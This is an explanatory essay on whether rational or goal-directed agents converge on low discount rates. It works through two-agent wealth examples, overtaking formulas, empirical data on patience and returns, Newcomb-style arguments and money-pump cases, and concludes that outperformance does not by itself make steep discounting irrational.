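# Do goal-directed agents converge on low discount rates because patient agents win in the long run?

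## What does it mean for agents to converge on low discount rates?

People tend to give less weight to a benefit the longer they must wait for it, so they may choose a small reward today over a larger one next year. Economists call this discounting, and the discount rate measures how fast the weight falls with delay. Pigeons, rats and monkeys often discount too, even when waiting would bring them more food, as Tannira and Bettencourt recount in *Why wait?* (2026). An agent with a low discount rate saves more than an agent with a high one, and savings compound, so the low-rate agent tends to end up richer over a long enough time. Some people conclude that agents which pursue their goals rationally will converge on low discount rates. Both "converge" and "discount rate" can mean several things here, and the conclusion is more plausible on some meanings than on others.

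A goal-directed agent is, roughly, a system whose behaviour makes sense as the pursuit of some aim. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies this, building on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that observers may credit a system with goals when doing so helps to predict it. The paper measures how much better an observer predicts the system by assuming that it optimises some utility function (a numerical scoring of outcomes) than by guessing at random. In its example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or its right. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum with two options. One that goes to it 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores zero. The measure works with any utility function, including one that covers only the next five minutes, so a goal-directed agent can be patient or impatient.

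### Pure and effective rates

The standard model of discounting dates from 1937, when the economist Paul Samuelson described an agent that adds up its utility period by period, multiplying each period's utility by a weight that shrinks with delay. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, write the weight on utility k periods ahead as

D(k) = (1 / (1 + ρ))^k

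where ρ is the pure discount rate, the rate at which the agent gives less weight to a benefit only because it comes later. The discount factor, β = 1 / (1 + ρ), is the weight on a benefit one period later relative to now, so a higher factor means more patience. In continuous time the weight becomes e^(−ρt). This is exponential discounting: the weight shrinks by the same proportion every year. At 1% a year, a benefit fifty years away keeps about 61% of its weight. At 5% it keeps about 8%. Samuelson did not put the model forward as a standard of good reasoning, and he called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people behave this way.

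Under hyperbolic discounting, the discount rate falls as the delay grows, which can lead an agent to reverse its plans as a date approaches. An agent with a fixed planning horizon gives weight to outcomes up to some date and none to later ones.

Of any two agents, the one with the lower pure discount rate is more patient. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Comparative Patience*, shows that a stricter definition fails. Under that definition, Alice is more patient than Bob only if postponing payoffs always lowers her utility proportionally less than it lowers his. If there is no final date, this definition cannot rank two exponential discounters with different rates. Suppose Bob has the higher rate. He gives almost no weight to payoffs two centuries away, so delaying them further barely affects him, but it still matters to Alice. A lower pure rate does guarantee something weaker, which is that whenever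 Bob would wait for a later prize instead of taking an earlier one, Alice would too.

An observer does not see the pure rate directly. Suppose an agent with ρ = 0, which cares about next year as much as today, can have 100 coins to spend now or 110 coins that will sit in a storehouse for a year. Robbers empty storehouses at a hazard rate of 10% a year, so the later coins survive with probability e^(−0.1), about 90%, and their expected value is 99.5 coins. If the agent wants as many coins as it can expect to get, it takes the 100 now and looks impatient, even though it has no time preference. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* uses the examples of a raided food store and a defaulting debtor, and gives the general result that a constant hazard rate λ produces the weight e^(−λt), the same curve as exponential discounting at rate λ. If the agent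 is unsure of the hazard rate and averages over the possibilities, the curve is roughly hyperbolic.

An agent's effective discount rate is the rate seen in its behaviour once risk of loss, available returns and uncertainty are added to its pure rate. Tannira and Bettencourt show that depreciation of a stored good raises the effective rate, as does volatility if the agent dislikes risk. For an agent with logarithmic utility, yearly volatility of 20% has the same effect on waiting as a return two percentage points lower. They also show that someone who observes only an agent's choices cannot tell whether the reward grows slowly or the agent discounts quickly.

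This makes patience hard to measure. Frederick and colleagues note that a person who prefers $100 now to $200 in ten years may simply expect to invest the $100 and have more than $200 by then. They also discuss an experiment whose subjects appeared to discount at 9% to 60% a year. These subjects had lived through three-digit inflation, and the experimenters had asked them to imagine that an institute "temporarily short of funds" would pay them later. Frederick and colleagues think that correcting for all this might leave no pure time preference. Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, describes the choice that would isolate pure time preference. An agent chooses between an early good and a late good, certain that it will get whichever it picks and that each will be worth just as much to it when it arrives. If the agent still prefers the early one, it has a positive pure rate.

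### Two agents and an argument

Imagine two agents, a patient one with a pure discount rate of 1% a year and an impatient one with a rate of 5%. Both have logarithmic utility, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. Both earn a 5% annual return on their wealth, have no other income, live indefinitely and face no risk.

Their best plans follow from the Keynes–Ramsey rule, a standard result of growth theory. With logarithmic utility the rule is short:

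growth rate of consumption = r − ρ

where r is the return on wealth. The patient agent's consumption therefore grows at 4% a year and the impatient agent's does not grow. The rule also fixes how much each spends at the start. A stream of consumption that begins at c and grows at r − ρ costs c / ρ today, so an agent with wealth W can afford to begin at c = ρW. Each agent spends a share of its wealth equal to its own pure rate.

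Each agent starts with 100 coins. The patient agent initially spends at a rate of 1 coin a year and reinvests the other 4 coins of its return. The impatient agent spends all 5, so its wealth stays at 100. After fifty years the patient agent has about 739 coins, and after a hundred years about 5,460.

The argument from figures like these to a conclusion about rational agents has no standard source, but parts of it appear in several places. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in *Why might the future be good?* (2013), argued that selection favours patience, so the people with most influence in a thousand years will be those who care today about what happens then. A later analysis, *Should we expect the future to be good*, divides his reasoning into three premises, but they lead to the conclusion that the future will be good, which is not a claim about rational discounting. The economist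 Robin Hanson, in *Long Views Are Coming*, expects competition to keep selecting for organisations and cultures that take longer views, until they dominate. His claim is partly about ability, since he thinks planning over long periods is hard and almost nothing alive does it well yet. Levine, Modica and colleagues (2015), in *Evolution of Impatience*, ask why evolution has not made people ever more patient if it favours the very long run.

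Written out as premises, the version about rationality goes like this:

1. Of two agents that earn the same return, the patient agent saves a larger share of its wealth.
2. The agent that saves the larger share has the faster-growing wealth.
3. Given enough time, faster growth overcomes any head start, so the patient agent ends up richer for good.
4. Wealth helps with almost any goal, so the richer agent is better placed to get what it wants.
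5. If one way of weighing the future leaves an agent worse placed in the long run than another way would, it is a defect, and a rational agent will avoid it or correct it.
6. So rational agents will have low discount rates.

The steps about saving, growth and overtaking are arithmetic, at least in the two-agent set-up with its fixed return and endless lives. The step from wealth to goals requires more than arithmetic, because the agents differ in *when* they want things as well as in how much they have. The premise about defects goes further, because it moves from a fact about two agents to a standard for judging a single agent.

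### Four things "converge" could mean

Someone who says that agents converge on low discount rates might mean that steep discounting is irrational. Whether this is true doesn't depend on competition, so the claim applies even to an agent alone on an island. It can also hold without anything changing over time, in which case "converge" is a loose way of saying that good reasoning leads every agent to a low discount rate.

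A different claim is that impatient agents will change their own preferences to become patient. An agent might edit its values directly or hand its wealth to a successor with a lower discount rate. It would make this decision using its old preferences, which discount the future at 5% a year.

The claim could also be that patient agents will come to hold most of the resources, an idea that goes back to a conjecture the economist Frank Ramsey made in 1928. This is selection, in which wealth shifts toward one kind of agent without any agent changing its preferences. In the example, the patient agent begins with half of the combined wealth and holds about 88% after fifty years and about 98% after a hundred. Both agents keep the discount rates they started with, and the impatient agent still has its 100 coins. But the average of the two rates, weighted by wealth, falls from 3% to about 1.1% over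 the century, which would make it look as if agents had become more patient.

Last, all agents might come to *behave* as if patient, so that their effective rates are low whatever their pure rates. Markets can bring about a limited version of this. If two agents with different pure rates can both borrow and lend at 5%, both should choose 100 coins today over 104 next year, but wait for 106, because each can then use the market to shift its spending to the dates it prefers. A test using offers of money would therefore measure a 5% discount rate for both, though their spending would still differ. That shared rate is the market's, which need not be low. Real people often don't follow the market rate even when choosing between sums of money. Frederick and colleagues note that the discount rates imputed from people's choices are much higher than market rates, and that limited access to credit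 cannot explain why someone with several thousand dollars in the bank at 4% would prefer $100 today to $150 in a year.

### Dominance within one agent and between two

The premise about defects gets much of its appeal from the word "worse", which can refer to two comparisons. In ordinary dominance, one option is at least as good as another in every state, and better in some, by the same agent's preferences. In cross-agent dominance, one kind of agent does better than another by an outside measure, such as wealth at every date after some point.

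Ahmed gives an example of the ordinary kind, with days in place of states. His agent Alice discounts in a time-inconsistent way. She accepts two trades, each of which suits her when she makes it, and together they reduce her well-being from 60 units to 50 on each of two days. The table lists her alongside the patient and impatient agents.

| | Comparison | Result | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dominance | Two schedules for Alice: 60 units of well-being on both days, or 50 on both | The first schedule is better on each day | Alice's own preferences |
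| Cross-agent dominance | The patient and the impatient agent, each starting with 100 coins and following its own best plan | The patient agent is richer at every later date, with 739 coins to 100 after fifty years | Wealth, which neither agent is trying to maximise |

Wealth is only one possible outside measure. Levine and colleagues use fitness, which in their model is an individual's total lifetime payoff, undiscounted no matter how steeply the individual discounts.

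Each agent prefers its own consumption plan, regardless of which agent ends up wealthier. An agent scores a plan by adding up the logarithm of consumption over all future time, discounted at its own rate. At the impatient agent's rate of 5% a year, its constant 5 coins a year scores about 32, and the patient agent's plan, which starts at 1 coin a year and grows, scores 16. At the patient agent's rate of 1% a year, the patient agent's plan scores 400 and the impatient agent's about 161.

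Neither plan is better for every agent that discounts the future. Whitmeyer proves that all such agents, whatever the shape of their discounting, agree in preferring one stream of utility to another exactly when the first stream's running total never falls behind. The impatient agent's running total leads for about eighty years and the patient agent's leads after that, so over a century the test ranks neither above the other. To get from the second row of the table to the first, and so to the premise about defects, a defender of the argument needs to show why the impatient agent, given what it cares about, should count the patient agent's 739 coins against its own plan.

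## How long does a patient agent take to overtake an impatient one?

In the example, both agents start with 100 coins, so the patient agent is richer from the first day on. If the impatient agent instead starts with 100,000 coins and the patient agent still starts with 100, the patient agent needs about 173 years to catch up. Everything else stays the same, including the discount rates (5% for the impatient agent and 1% for the patient one) and the 5% return.

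### The formula

Since an agent with logarithmic utility spends a share ρ of its wealth each year, its wealth W grows at the rate r − ρ:

W(t) = W(0) × e^((r − ρ)t)

Let d be the impatient agent's pure rate minus the patient agent's, here 0.04, and let G be the wealth gap, the impatient agent's starting wealth divided by the patient agent's. If we divide the patient agent's wealth at time t by the impatient agent's, the return r cancels:

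patient wealth / impatient wealth = e^(dt) / G

The two are equally rich when e^(dt) has grown to G. Taking logarithms gives the overtaking time, after which the patient agent is richer for good:

t* = ln(G) / d

The time needed to close the gap grows with the gap's logarithm, so each tenfold increase in the gap adds only 58 years. The difference in discount rates matters more. If the rates were 1% and 2%, the thousandfold gap would take 691 years to close.

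The return doesn't appear in the formula, so the patient agent can overtake without getting any richer. With a return of zero, its wealth shrinks by 1% a year and the impatient agent's by 5%. The patient agent still catches up after 173 years, when each has about 18 coins left. By then it has less than a fifth of what it started with, which is a problem for the argument's step from being richer to being better placed.

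Logarithmic utility is one case of constant relative risk aversion, in which a number θ sets how quickly an extra coin loses value as consumption rises. Doubling consumption divides the value of an extra coin by 2^θ, and θ = 1 is the logarithmic case. The growth rate of consumption becomes (r − ρ)/θ, the rule that Epper, Fehr and colleagues (2020), in *Time Discounting and Wealth Inequality*, use in their model of saving over a lifetime. If life has no end date, wealth grows at that rate too, and the overtaking time becomes

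t* = θ × ln(G) / d

An agent with a high θ dislikes uneven consumption, so even a patient one won't cut its spending sharply now to have much more later. At θ = 2, the patient agent spends 3% of its wealth a year instead of 1%, its wealth grows at 2% instead of 4%, and overtaking takes twice as long. A θ below 1 makes overtaking faster, but at θ = 0.8 or below, the patient agent in the example has no best plan, because it would always gain by postponing its spending further.

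| Wealth gap G | Years until the patient agent is richer (θ = 1) | The same with θ = 2 | Years until the patient agent also consumes more (θ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal wealth) | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 10 | 58 | 115 | 98 |
| 1,000 | 173 | 345 | 213 |
| 1,000,000 | 345 | 691 | 386 |

The times in the last column are later because the patient agent gets ahead by spending less. When the two agents have equal wealth, the patient one consumes a fifth as much as the impatient one. The ratio then grows by 4% a year, so the patient agent needs ln(5)/0.04, or about 40 years, to catch up in consumption. With logarithmic utility this lag is the same for every initial wealth gap, so an agent that cares about consumption rather than wealth has to wait about 40 years longer to come out ahead.

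These times are long compared with a human life. Over forty years, a four-point difference in discount rates can close a wealth gap of at most about five to one. Data from Denmark suggest that patience helps but a head start helps more, at least within one lifetime. Epper and colleagues measured the patience of about 3,600 middle-aged Danes by having them choose between earlier and later payments, then checked official records of their wealth. From 2001 to 2015, the most patient third ranked six to seven percentiles higher in the wealth distribution than the least patient third. Patience predicted a person's rank about as well as education did, and half as well as their parents' wealth did. Controlling for income, schooling, inheritance and dozens of other factors shrank the link by only a quarter, but researchers can't assign patience at random, so some other cause may remain.

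The Danish results don't give usable numbers for the formula, however. The choices implied average discount rates of 39% to 51% a year, depending on the method. An agent that spent 39% of its wealth each year and earned a 5% return would have about 3% left after a decade. The experiment is better at ranking people by patience than at measuring ρ. The patient group's lead also stayed about the same size for fifteen years, whereas the formula predicts that it would grow. That isn't strong evidence against the formula, because ranks are a coarse measure of the ratio between two fortunes, and real people don't plan for endless lives.

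### End dates and hazards

Suppose the contest stops after T years, on a date that neither agent foresaw. The patient agent is ahead by then only if the gap G is smaller than e^(dT). With d = 0.04 and T = 100, it can make up a gap of up to about 55 to one.

If both agents know the date, they plan to have spent everything by then, and catching up gets harder. From the general solution that Epper and colleagues derive, an agent with logarithmic utility and no other income starts by consuming

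c(0) = ρW(0) / (1 − e^(−ρT))

With a century to go and 100 coins, the patient agent now starts by spending 1.58 coins a year instead of 1, while the impatient agent's spending rises only from 5 to 5.03. The end date affects the patient agent more because it was saving for the years after T. If the impatient agent starts with ten times as much wealth, the patient one overtakes it after 76 years instead of 58. If the impatient agent starts with more than about 17 times as much, the patient one never catches up. Any lead is also temporary, because both agents' wealth runs down to zero at T. Still, Epper and colleagues prove that, of two people with the same resources and the same lifespan, the more patient one is richer at every age in between.

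More often the end date is unknown. *Should Patient Philanthropists Invest Differently* lists reasons why even a philanthropist with no pure time preference should discount the future. Extinction or an economic collapse could make the money useless, someone could seize or steal it, and later generations might spend it on other things. Extinction would end the contest for both agents, but a thief might rob only one of them.

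Take the common kind, a hazard rate h at which the whole contest ends for both. The chance that it is still going after t years is e^(−ht). Putting in the overtaking time for logarithmic utility gives

chance of reaching t* = G^(−h/d)

At a hazard of 1% a year, the patient agent has a 56% chance of reaching the overtaking time from a tenfold gap, 18% from a thousandfold gap and 3% from a millionfold gap. If the hazard rate equals the difference in discount rates, the chance is 1/G. A higher θ also lowers the chance, because the wait is longer. With θ = 2, the chance from a thousandfold gap falls from 18% to about 3%.

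The hazard changes the odds of reaching the overtaking time but not the overtaking time itself. Each agent has less reason to save when everything may end, so each adds h to its pure discount rate and spends more. At h = 1%, the patient agent behaves as if it discounted at 2% and the impatient agent as if it discounted at 6%. The patient agent's wealth then grows at 3% a year, while the impatient agent's shrinks at 1%. The difference is still four percentage points, so until everything ends, the ratio of their wealth follows the same path as it would without the hazard.

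But if the agents start with 100 and 100,000 coins, they now have about 17,800 coins each when their wealth becomes equal, instead of 100,000. If they start with equal wealth, the patient agent's consumption catches up after 27 years instead of 40, because it starts at a third of the impatient agent's instead of a fifth.

### A return advantage for the rich

So far both agents have earned the same return. Suppose the richer one earns a more, because it can hire better advisers, say, or gets better terms from its bank. The patient agent now gains on it at the rate d − a, and the overtaking time with logarithmic utility is

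t* = ln(G) / (d − a)

An advantage of two percentage points for the impatient agent doubles the time needed to close a thousandfold gap, to 345 years. At four points the gap never closes, and above four it keeps widening. This threshold is the same for any θ, because θ scales both agents' growth rates by the same factor.

This only happens if the advantage lasts, which depends on what the advantage is tied to. For example, suppose agents earn 5% if they have less than a million coins and 10% if they have more. The patient agent starts with 1,000 coins and the impatient agent with a million. The patient agent falls further behind for the first 173 years, until the impatient agent has about 5,600 times as much. But by then the patient agent has a million coins too, so it also earns 10%, and it overtakes after another 216 years. An advantage tied to absolute size only delays the patient agent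 if it can grow to that size. It stays behind permanently only if the advantage goes to whoever is *relatively* rich, or if it can't reach the necessary size.

Some estimates put such advantages among real investors at close to four percentage points or more. In the United States, Xavier (2020) finds that the average yearly return rises from 3.6% at the 20th percentile of wealth to 8.3% at the 99th. In Sweden, *Rich Pickings* (Bach, Calvet and Sodini 2020) estimates that households' expected yearly return on net wealth, above the risk-free rate, is 0.4% for the second-poorest tenth, 4.5% to 5% for a broad middle group and 8.3% for the richest 0.01%. Taken at face value, these figures imply that a patient agent in the second-poorest tenth could never catch an impatient one at the top. A patient agent in the middle group could, but would need between 1,000 and 3,500 years to close a thousandfold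 gap.

Taking the difference in returns at face value is probably too pessimistic, because Bach and colleagues attribute most of it to risk. They find no sign that rich Swedes pick investments unusually well. Rich households hold more shares and private businesses, which return more on average because they are riskier, and a patient agent willing to bear the same risk could earn much the same return. Volatility also lowers a fortune's long-run growth rate below its average return, by roughly half the variance. For the top 0.01%, the risk specific to each household's own holdings has a volatility of 27.5% a year, which lowers annual growth by nearly four percentage points, about as much as their average return exceeds that of households in the middle.

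Norwegian data make it harder to attribute richer people's higher returns entirely to risk. *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth* (Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues, 2020) finds that richer people earn higher returns even within narrow asset classes, and even after adjusting for how much their returns fluctuate. Banks, for example, often pay a higher rate on larger deposits. Bach and colleagues object that the Norwegian study measures the returns of private firms from their accounts and tax values. When Fagereng and colleagues used market-based values instead, the pattern held except perhaps among the very richest.

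They find a gap of 18 percentage points between the returns of people at the 10th and 90th percentiles of net worth, but it is little help in judging whether a patient agent would overtake an impatient one. People at the 10th percentile owe more than they own, so they have no wealth to compound, and their debts drive much of the gap. For financial assets alone, the gap is 1.6 points, which would slow a patient agent but not stop it. Persistent differences in returns between individuals may be more relevant. These have a standard deviation of about five points, so a patient agent who invests badly could stay behind an impatient one who invests well, whichever started out richer.

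The link between wealth and returns isn't universal, either. Longmuir (2026) finds no systematic relation between financial wealth and returns in the Netherlands.

University endowments are closer to the agents in the formula, because universities mean them to last indefinitely. Institutional Investor's *Performance of Small and Large Endowments Once Again Diverge* gives figures for American colleges up to 2024. Over 25 years, endowments of more than $5 billion averaged 8.5% a year and those under $50 million averaged 4.5%. That four-point difference would exactly cancel the patient agent's advantage. Over the last ten of those years the difference was only 1.8 points. At that difference, a patient endowment would need 209 years to close a hundredfold gap, instead of 115. In both 2023 and 2024 the small endowments did better, because they held more publicly traded shares, which rose in those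 years. In the following year's survey by NACUBO, the association of American college business officers, only 1.3 points separated the best size group from the worst. So large endowments do seem to have had a long-run advantage, but it came from a particular mix of investments and has not been steady enough to extrapolate over centuries.

### Too poor to save

An agent may also be unable to save because it needs everything it has. Suppose it must consume at least 1 coin a year to survive and has no income except a 5% return. It needs 20 coins to live off the return alone. With less than that, its wealth shrinks even if it consumes the bare minimum:

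W(t) = 20 − (20 − W(0)) × e^(0.05t)

If the agent starts with 10 coins, it has about 7 left after five years, 3.5 after ten, and none after 14. A pure discount rate of zero would not help, because the agent has no spending it could cut. An agent that starts with 19 coins also runs out, after about 60 years.

Above the threshold, a patient agent can again overtake an impatient one, but more slowly than the simple formula predicts. If utility depends on the logarithm of consumption minus the minimum, each agent in effect sets aside 20 coins to pay for its needs forever, and only the rest grows at r − ρ. If a patient agent starts with 21 coins and an impatient one with 21,000, the impatient agent has 1,000 times as much wealth but 20,980 times as much left after setting aside the 20 coins. The patient agent therefore takes about 249 years to overtake it, instead of 173.

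Wages lower the threshold. With wages of 0.6 coins a year, the agent needs only 0.4 from its investments, so 8 coins are enough. The agent that would have starved with 10 coins can start to save. The threshold therefore matters less for people with jobs than for agents that live entirely off capital.

In the Danish data, the link between patience and wealth disappears at the bottom of the distribution, but Epper and colleagues attribute this to limits on borrowing. People with low but differing patience would all like to borrow more, but lenders refuse, so they end up with the same low wealth. Consistent with this, the link was small and statistically insignificant among people with few liquid assets, and strong among the rest. Borrowing limits restrict how far impatient people's wealth can fall. The study doesn't test whether a subsistence threshold keeps patient people from building wealth.

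### Assumptions that must hold for centuries

The formula requires both agents to earn the same return. With logarithmic utility, that return doesn't have to be constant, because each agent spends a constant share of its wealth whatever the return. If returns fall as capital accumulates, they fall for both agents, so the patient agent overtakes at the same time but with less wealth than it would have had at a fixed 5%. A fixed return matters more for how rich the patient agent eventually becomes and for whether a poor agent can live off its capital.

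Each agent must also be free to reinvest as much as it likes. *Two Arguments Against Patient Philanthropy* cites the philosopher David Thorstad, who notes that most Western democracies outlaw patient philanthropy, the practice of letting a fund grow for a very long time before spending it. If a law made every fund pay out at least 5% of its wealth a year, the patient agent would lose its whole advantage, since both agents would then spend at the same rate. Institutions may also choose to spend about that much. The colleges in NACUBO's latest survey plan for the long term, but they spent 4.9% of their endowments on average, almost the same share as the impatient agent in the example.

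Property must also stay secure for the whole period. A fund can cease to exist for legal, political or operational reasons, and if savers are more exposed to seizure than spenders, the patient agent may never benefit from its lead. The formula also ignores any effect of one agent's spending on the other. *Estimating the Philanthropic Discount Rate* makes a similar simplification in analyzing how fast a philanthropist should spend. It assumes that a cause has a single funder, or that all its funders coordinate, and notes that other funders would change the problem substantially.

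Preferences must stay the same too. If the patient agent dies after thirty years and leaves its wealth to heirs who discount at 5%, the thousandfold gap will have narrowed to about 300 to one, and it will stay there. Patience seems fairly durable within a single life. Epper and colleagues found that the attitudes to waiting that about 2,500 Danes reported at ages 18 to 21 still predicted their wealth some thirty years later. But 173 years is about six generations, and a family or foundation would have to pass on its patience along with its money each time.

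## Does being outperformed make a steep discounter irrational?

Suppose both agents start with 100 coins, property stays safe for centuries, and the patient agent ends up many times richer. The impatient agent could have had the same fortune by following the patient agent's plan. The premise about defects holds only if the impatient agent made a mistake by not following it.

### Scoring each plan at both discount rates

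By the impatient agent's own weights, the patient agent's plan scores lower than its own. A difference in score is hard to picture, so it helps to convert it into a permanent cut in consumption. If an agent with logarithmic utility loses a share x of its consumption at every date, its utility at each date falls by −ln(1 − x). Added up over all future time at the agent's own discount rate, this lowers its score by

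−ln(1 − x) / ρ

Setting this equal to the difference in score gives the cut that would hurt as much as switching plans.

The impatient agent plans to consume 5 coins a year for ever, which at its own rate scores ln(5)/0.05, or 32.2. Under the patient agent's plan, consumption is e^(0.04t). The logarithm of that is 0.04t, and the score is 0.04/0.05², or 16. So

−ln(1 − x) = 0.05 × (32.2 − 16) = 0.81

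and x is about 55%. Adopting the patient plan would be as bad for the impatient agent as living on 2.2 coins a year for ever instead of 5.

The patient agent would lose even more by swapping. At a rate of 1%, its own plan scores 0.04/0.01², or 400, and the impatient plan scores ln(5)/0.01, or 161. So

−ln(1 − x) = 0.01 × (400 − 161) = 2.39

and x is about 91%. That this figure is larger isn't evidence for patience, because each figure uses a different agent's weights.

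The two agents disagree because they weight dates differently. With exponential weights, an agent's weighted average date is 1/ρ years away, which is 20 years for the impatient agent and 100 for the patient one. Consumption under the patient plan takes 40 years to catch up with consumption under the impatient plan. An exponential discounter with logarithmic utility prefers the patient plan exactly when 0.04/ρ² exceeds ln(5)/ρ, which means its discount rate is below about 2.5% and its average date is more than about 40 years away.

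So neither plan dominates the other in the ordinary sense, and choosing to rank the agents by their wealth after a century already favors the patient one. An observer could just as well rank them by how many coins each has consumed so far, and the impatient agent would then lead for the first 66 years.

### The "why ain'cha rich?" argument

Decision theorists have argued since the 1970s over a similar taunt from Newcomb's problem. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that one, and otherwise left it empty. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take only the opaque box average $990,000 and people who take both average $11,000.

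Evidential decision theory recommends taking one box, because doing so is good evidence that the million is there. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the choice can't change what is in the opaque box and taking both adds $1,000. Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, describe the one-boxers' winnings as the basis of the best-known argument for the evidential theory. They argue that causal decision theory commits its followers to an option that everyone can see in advance will do worse on average.

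The philosopher David Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, answers as a two-boxer. He says he never had a choice about the million, because the box was already empty when he chose, and "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He credits the point to Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who had observed that anyone good enough at predicting irrational behaviour can reward it. But Lewis admits that this needn't move a one-boxer, and he calls the result a standoff. By the one-boxer's standard, expecting a choice to go with a million dollars is enough to make it rational, so a one-boxer can't agree that the predictor is rewarding irrationality.

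Lewis's reply doesn't work for the impatient saver, because nobody kept a fortune from it. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines a dinner where causal decision theorists choose from a five-star menu and evidential ones choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The causal theorists eat better, but only because they had better options. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, likewise separates doing well because of one's opportunities from doing well because of one's decisions. The two savers had the same opportunities: 100 coins each and a 5% return. The impatient one could have had 739 coins after fifty years and chose not to. In Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a two-boxer comes to treat the wealth an agent creates as the sign of rational choice. That standard wouldn't help the impatient saver either, because the patient saver's extra wealth comes entirely from its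 own decisions.

But the impatient saver can explain why it isn't rich more easily than the two-boxer can. One-boxers and two-boxers both want as many dollars as they can get, so a two-boxer has to admit that it would have liked the million. The impatient saver doesn't want 739 coins in fifty years if it has to give up most of its spending now to get them. It can reply that it isn't rich because it spent the money, as it intended to.

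Even between agents that want the same thing, average winnings can mislead. Wells describes a two-step game in which followers of evidential decision theory predictably do worse. Ahmed objected that the two kinds of agent aren't comparable, because they have different evidence about what they will do later. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, replies that the same is true in Newcomb's problem, and offers a game that avoids the objection. A player sees a coin toss and announces "Up" or "Down". A demon, who has predicted the player's strategy but hasn't seen the coin, then guesses how it landed. On heads, every theory recommends "Up". On tails, evidential decision theory recommends "Down", which reveals how the coin landed, and its followers average 42 points over the whole game. Gallow's version of causal decision theory recommends "Up" on tails too, so the demon has to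 guess blindly and the player averages 127.

Most of that advantage comes from a 400-point prize for saying "Up" on heads when the demon guesses wrong. If the prize were below 60, the evidential player would do better on average. Yet the size of the prize doesn't affect what a player should do on tails, the only case where the two theories disagree. Weatherson concludes that this kind of comparison measures which theory a player would have been better off adopting at the start, not which choice is rational.

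Similarly, if the impatient saver starts with ten times as much wealth as the patient one and the contest stops without warning after fifty years, the impatient saver is still ahead, by 1,000 coins to 739. If it stops after sixty years, the patient saver is ahead. Neither saver considered the stopping date in their reasoning, so it is odd to let that date determine which of them reasoned well.

### Is wealth useful whatever the agent wants?

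A defender of the argument can reply that wealth helps with almost any goal. An agent that wants to build ships, feed its children or prove theorems can do more of it with more money, so whatever the impatient agent wants, it should want to be rich.

This is persuasive about wealth at a single date. An agent that keeps its coins in a jar when it could earn 5% at no risk is wasting them by its own standards, however impatient it is. But the impatient agent wastes nothing in this sense. At a 5% return, the 739 coins that the patient agent holds in year 50 are worth 61 coins today. In effect, the patient agent sets aside 39 of its 100 coins for the first fifty years and the rest for later, while the impatient agent sets aside 92 for the first fifty years. Each has put its coins toward the dates it cares about, and having more in year 50 doesn't help someone who is trying to get through this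 winter.

The defence works better for an agent that is unsure what it will want, since savings keep its options open. The agent still has to decide how much to give up now for those later wants, and that depends partly on its pure discount rate, which helps determine how much weight it gives them.

We can test wealth as the measure by imagining a third saver who starts with 100 coins, earns the same 5% and never spends anything.

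| | Wealth after 50 years | Total consumed by then | Wealth after 100 years | Total consumed by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never spends | 1,218 | 0 | 14,841 | 0 |
| Patient agent (1%) | 739 | 160 | 5,460 | 1,340 |
| Impatient agent (5%) | 100 | 250 | 100 | 500 |

A saver that never spends is richer than the patient agent at every date after the start. If being poorer in the long run were a defect, the patient agent would have it too, and the ideal agent would be one that gets nothing from its money. With logarithmic utility, never consuming anything gives a lifetime utility of minus infinity at any discount rate.

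The defender might measure success by late consumption instead of late wealth, which rules out the saver that never spends. But the patient agent also loses by this measure. An agent that discounts at 0.1% a year starts by consuming a tenth as much as the patient agent, overtakes it in consumption after about 256 years, and stays ahead. An agent that discounts at 0.01% eventually overtakes that one, and the sequence has no end. At a rate of exactly zero, the agent spends none of its wealth, so it is the saver that the defender wanted to rule out. To stop somewhere in this sequence, the defender must say how much an early coin of consumption is worth relative to a late one, which is what the two agents disagreed about.

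### Preference reversals and money pumps

An agent can also be irrational by its own standards if its preferences conflict. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes an academic who prefers job contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. A dean charges $20 for each swap, and after three swaps the academic has contract A again and is $60 poorer. Gustafsson thinks such a case shows irrationality only if the victim knows the whole set-up in advance, because anyone can lose to someone who knows more.

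In 1955, the economist Robert Strotz asked under what conditions an agent that plans its consumption will still want to follow the plan later, as Callender recounts in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*. Economists commonly take his theorem to show that only exponential discounters are sure to want to follow their plans.

Suppose a hyperbolic discounter gives a benefit t years away a weight of 1/(1 + t). It is due to receive 100 melons in year 10 and another 100 in year 11. Melons don't keep, and each is worth the same to the agent when eaten.

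- Today, a trader offers it 55 extra melons in year 11 for 50 of the melons due in year 10. The weights are 1/12 and 1/11, so it values the gain at 4.58 and the loss at 4.55, and accepts. It now has 50 melons coming in year 10 and 155 in year 11.
- In year 10, the trader offers it 46 melons at once for 90 of next year's. The weights are now 1 and 1/2, so it values the gain at 46 and the loss at 45, and accepts again.

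The agent ends up with 96 melons in year 10 and 65 in year 11, when it could have had 100 in both years. Foreseeing the second offer doesn't prevent this if the offer is coming anyway, as Ahmed points out for a similar case. Refusing the first offer would then leave the agent with 146 melons in year 10 and 10 in year 11, which from today's standpoint looks slightly worse than 96 and 65. Foresight does help if the trader makes the second offer only to agents that took the first, since the agent can then refuse the first and keep its 200 melons.

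The same offers could go to an exponential discounter that is far more impatient than the one in the main example. Its weights halve every year, which is a pure rate of about 69% in continuous time. Both today and in year 10, it values a melon in year 11 at half a melon in year 10. It turns down the first trade and takes the second, which leaves it with 146 melons in year 10 and 10 in year 11. The agent would have approved of this deal at any earlier date, though it may look reckless. Every trade it accepts raises the same sum, its year-10 melons plus half its year-11 melons, so no series of trades can leave it with fewer melons in both years. The same proof works for any constant rate, including 5%.

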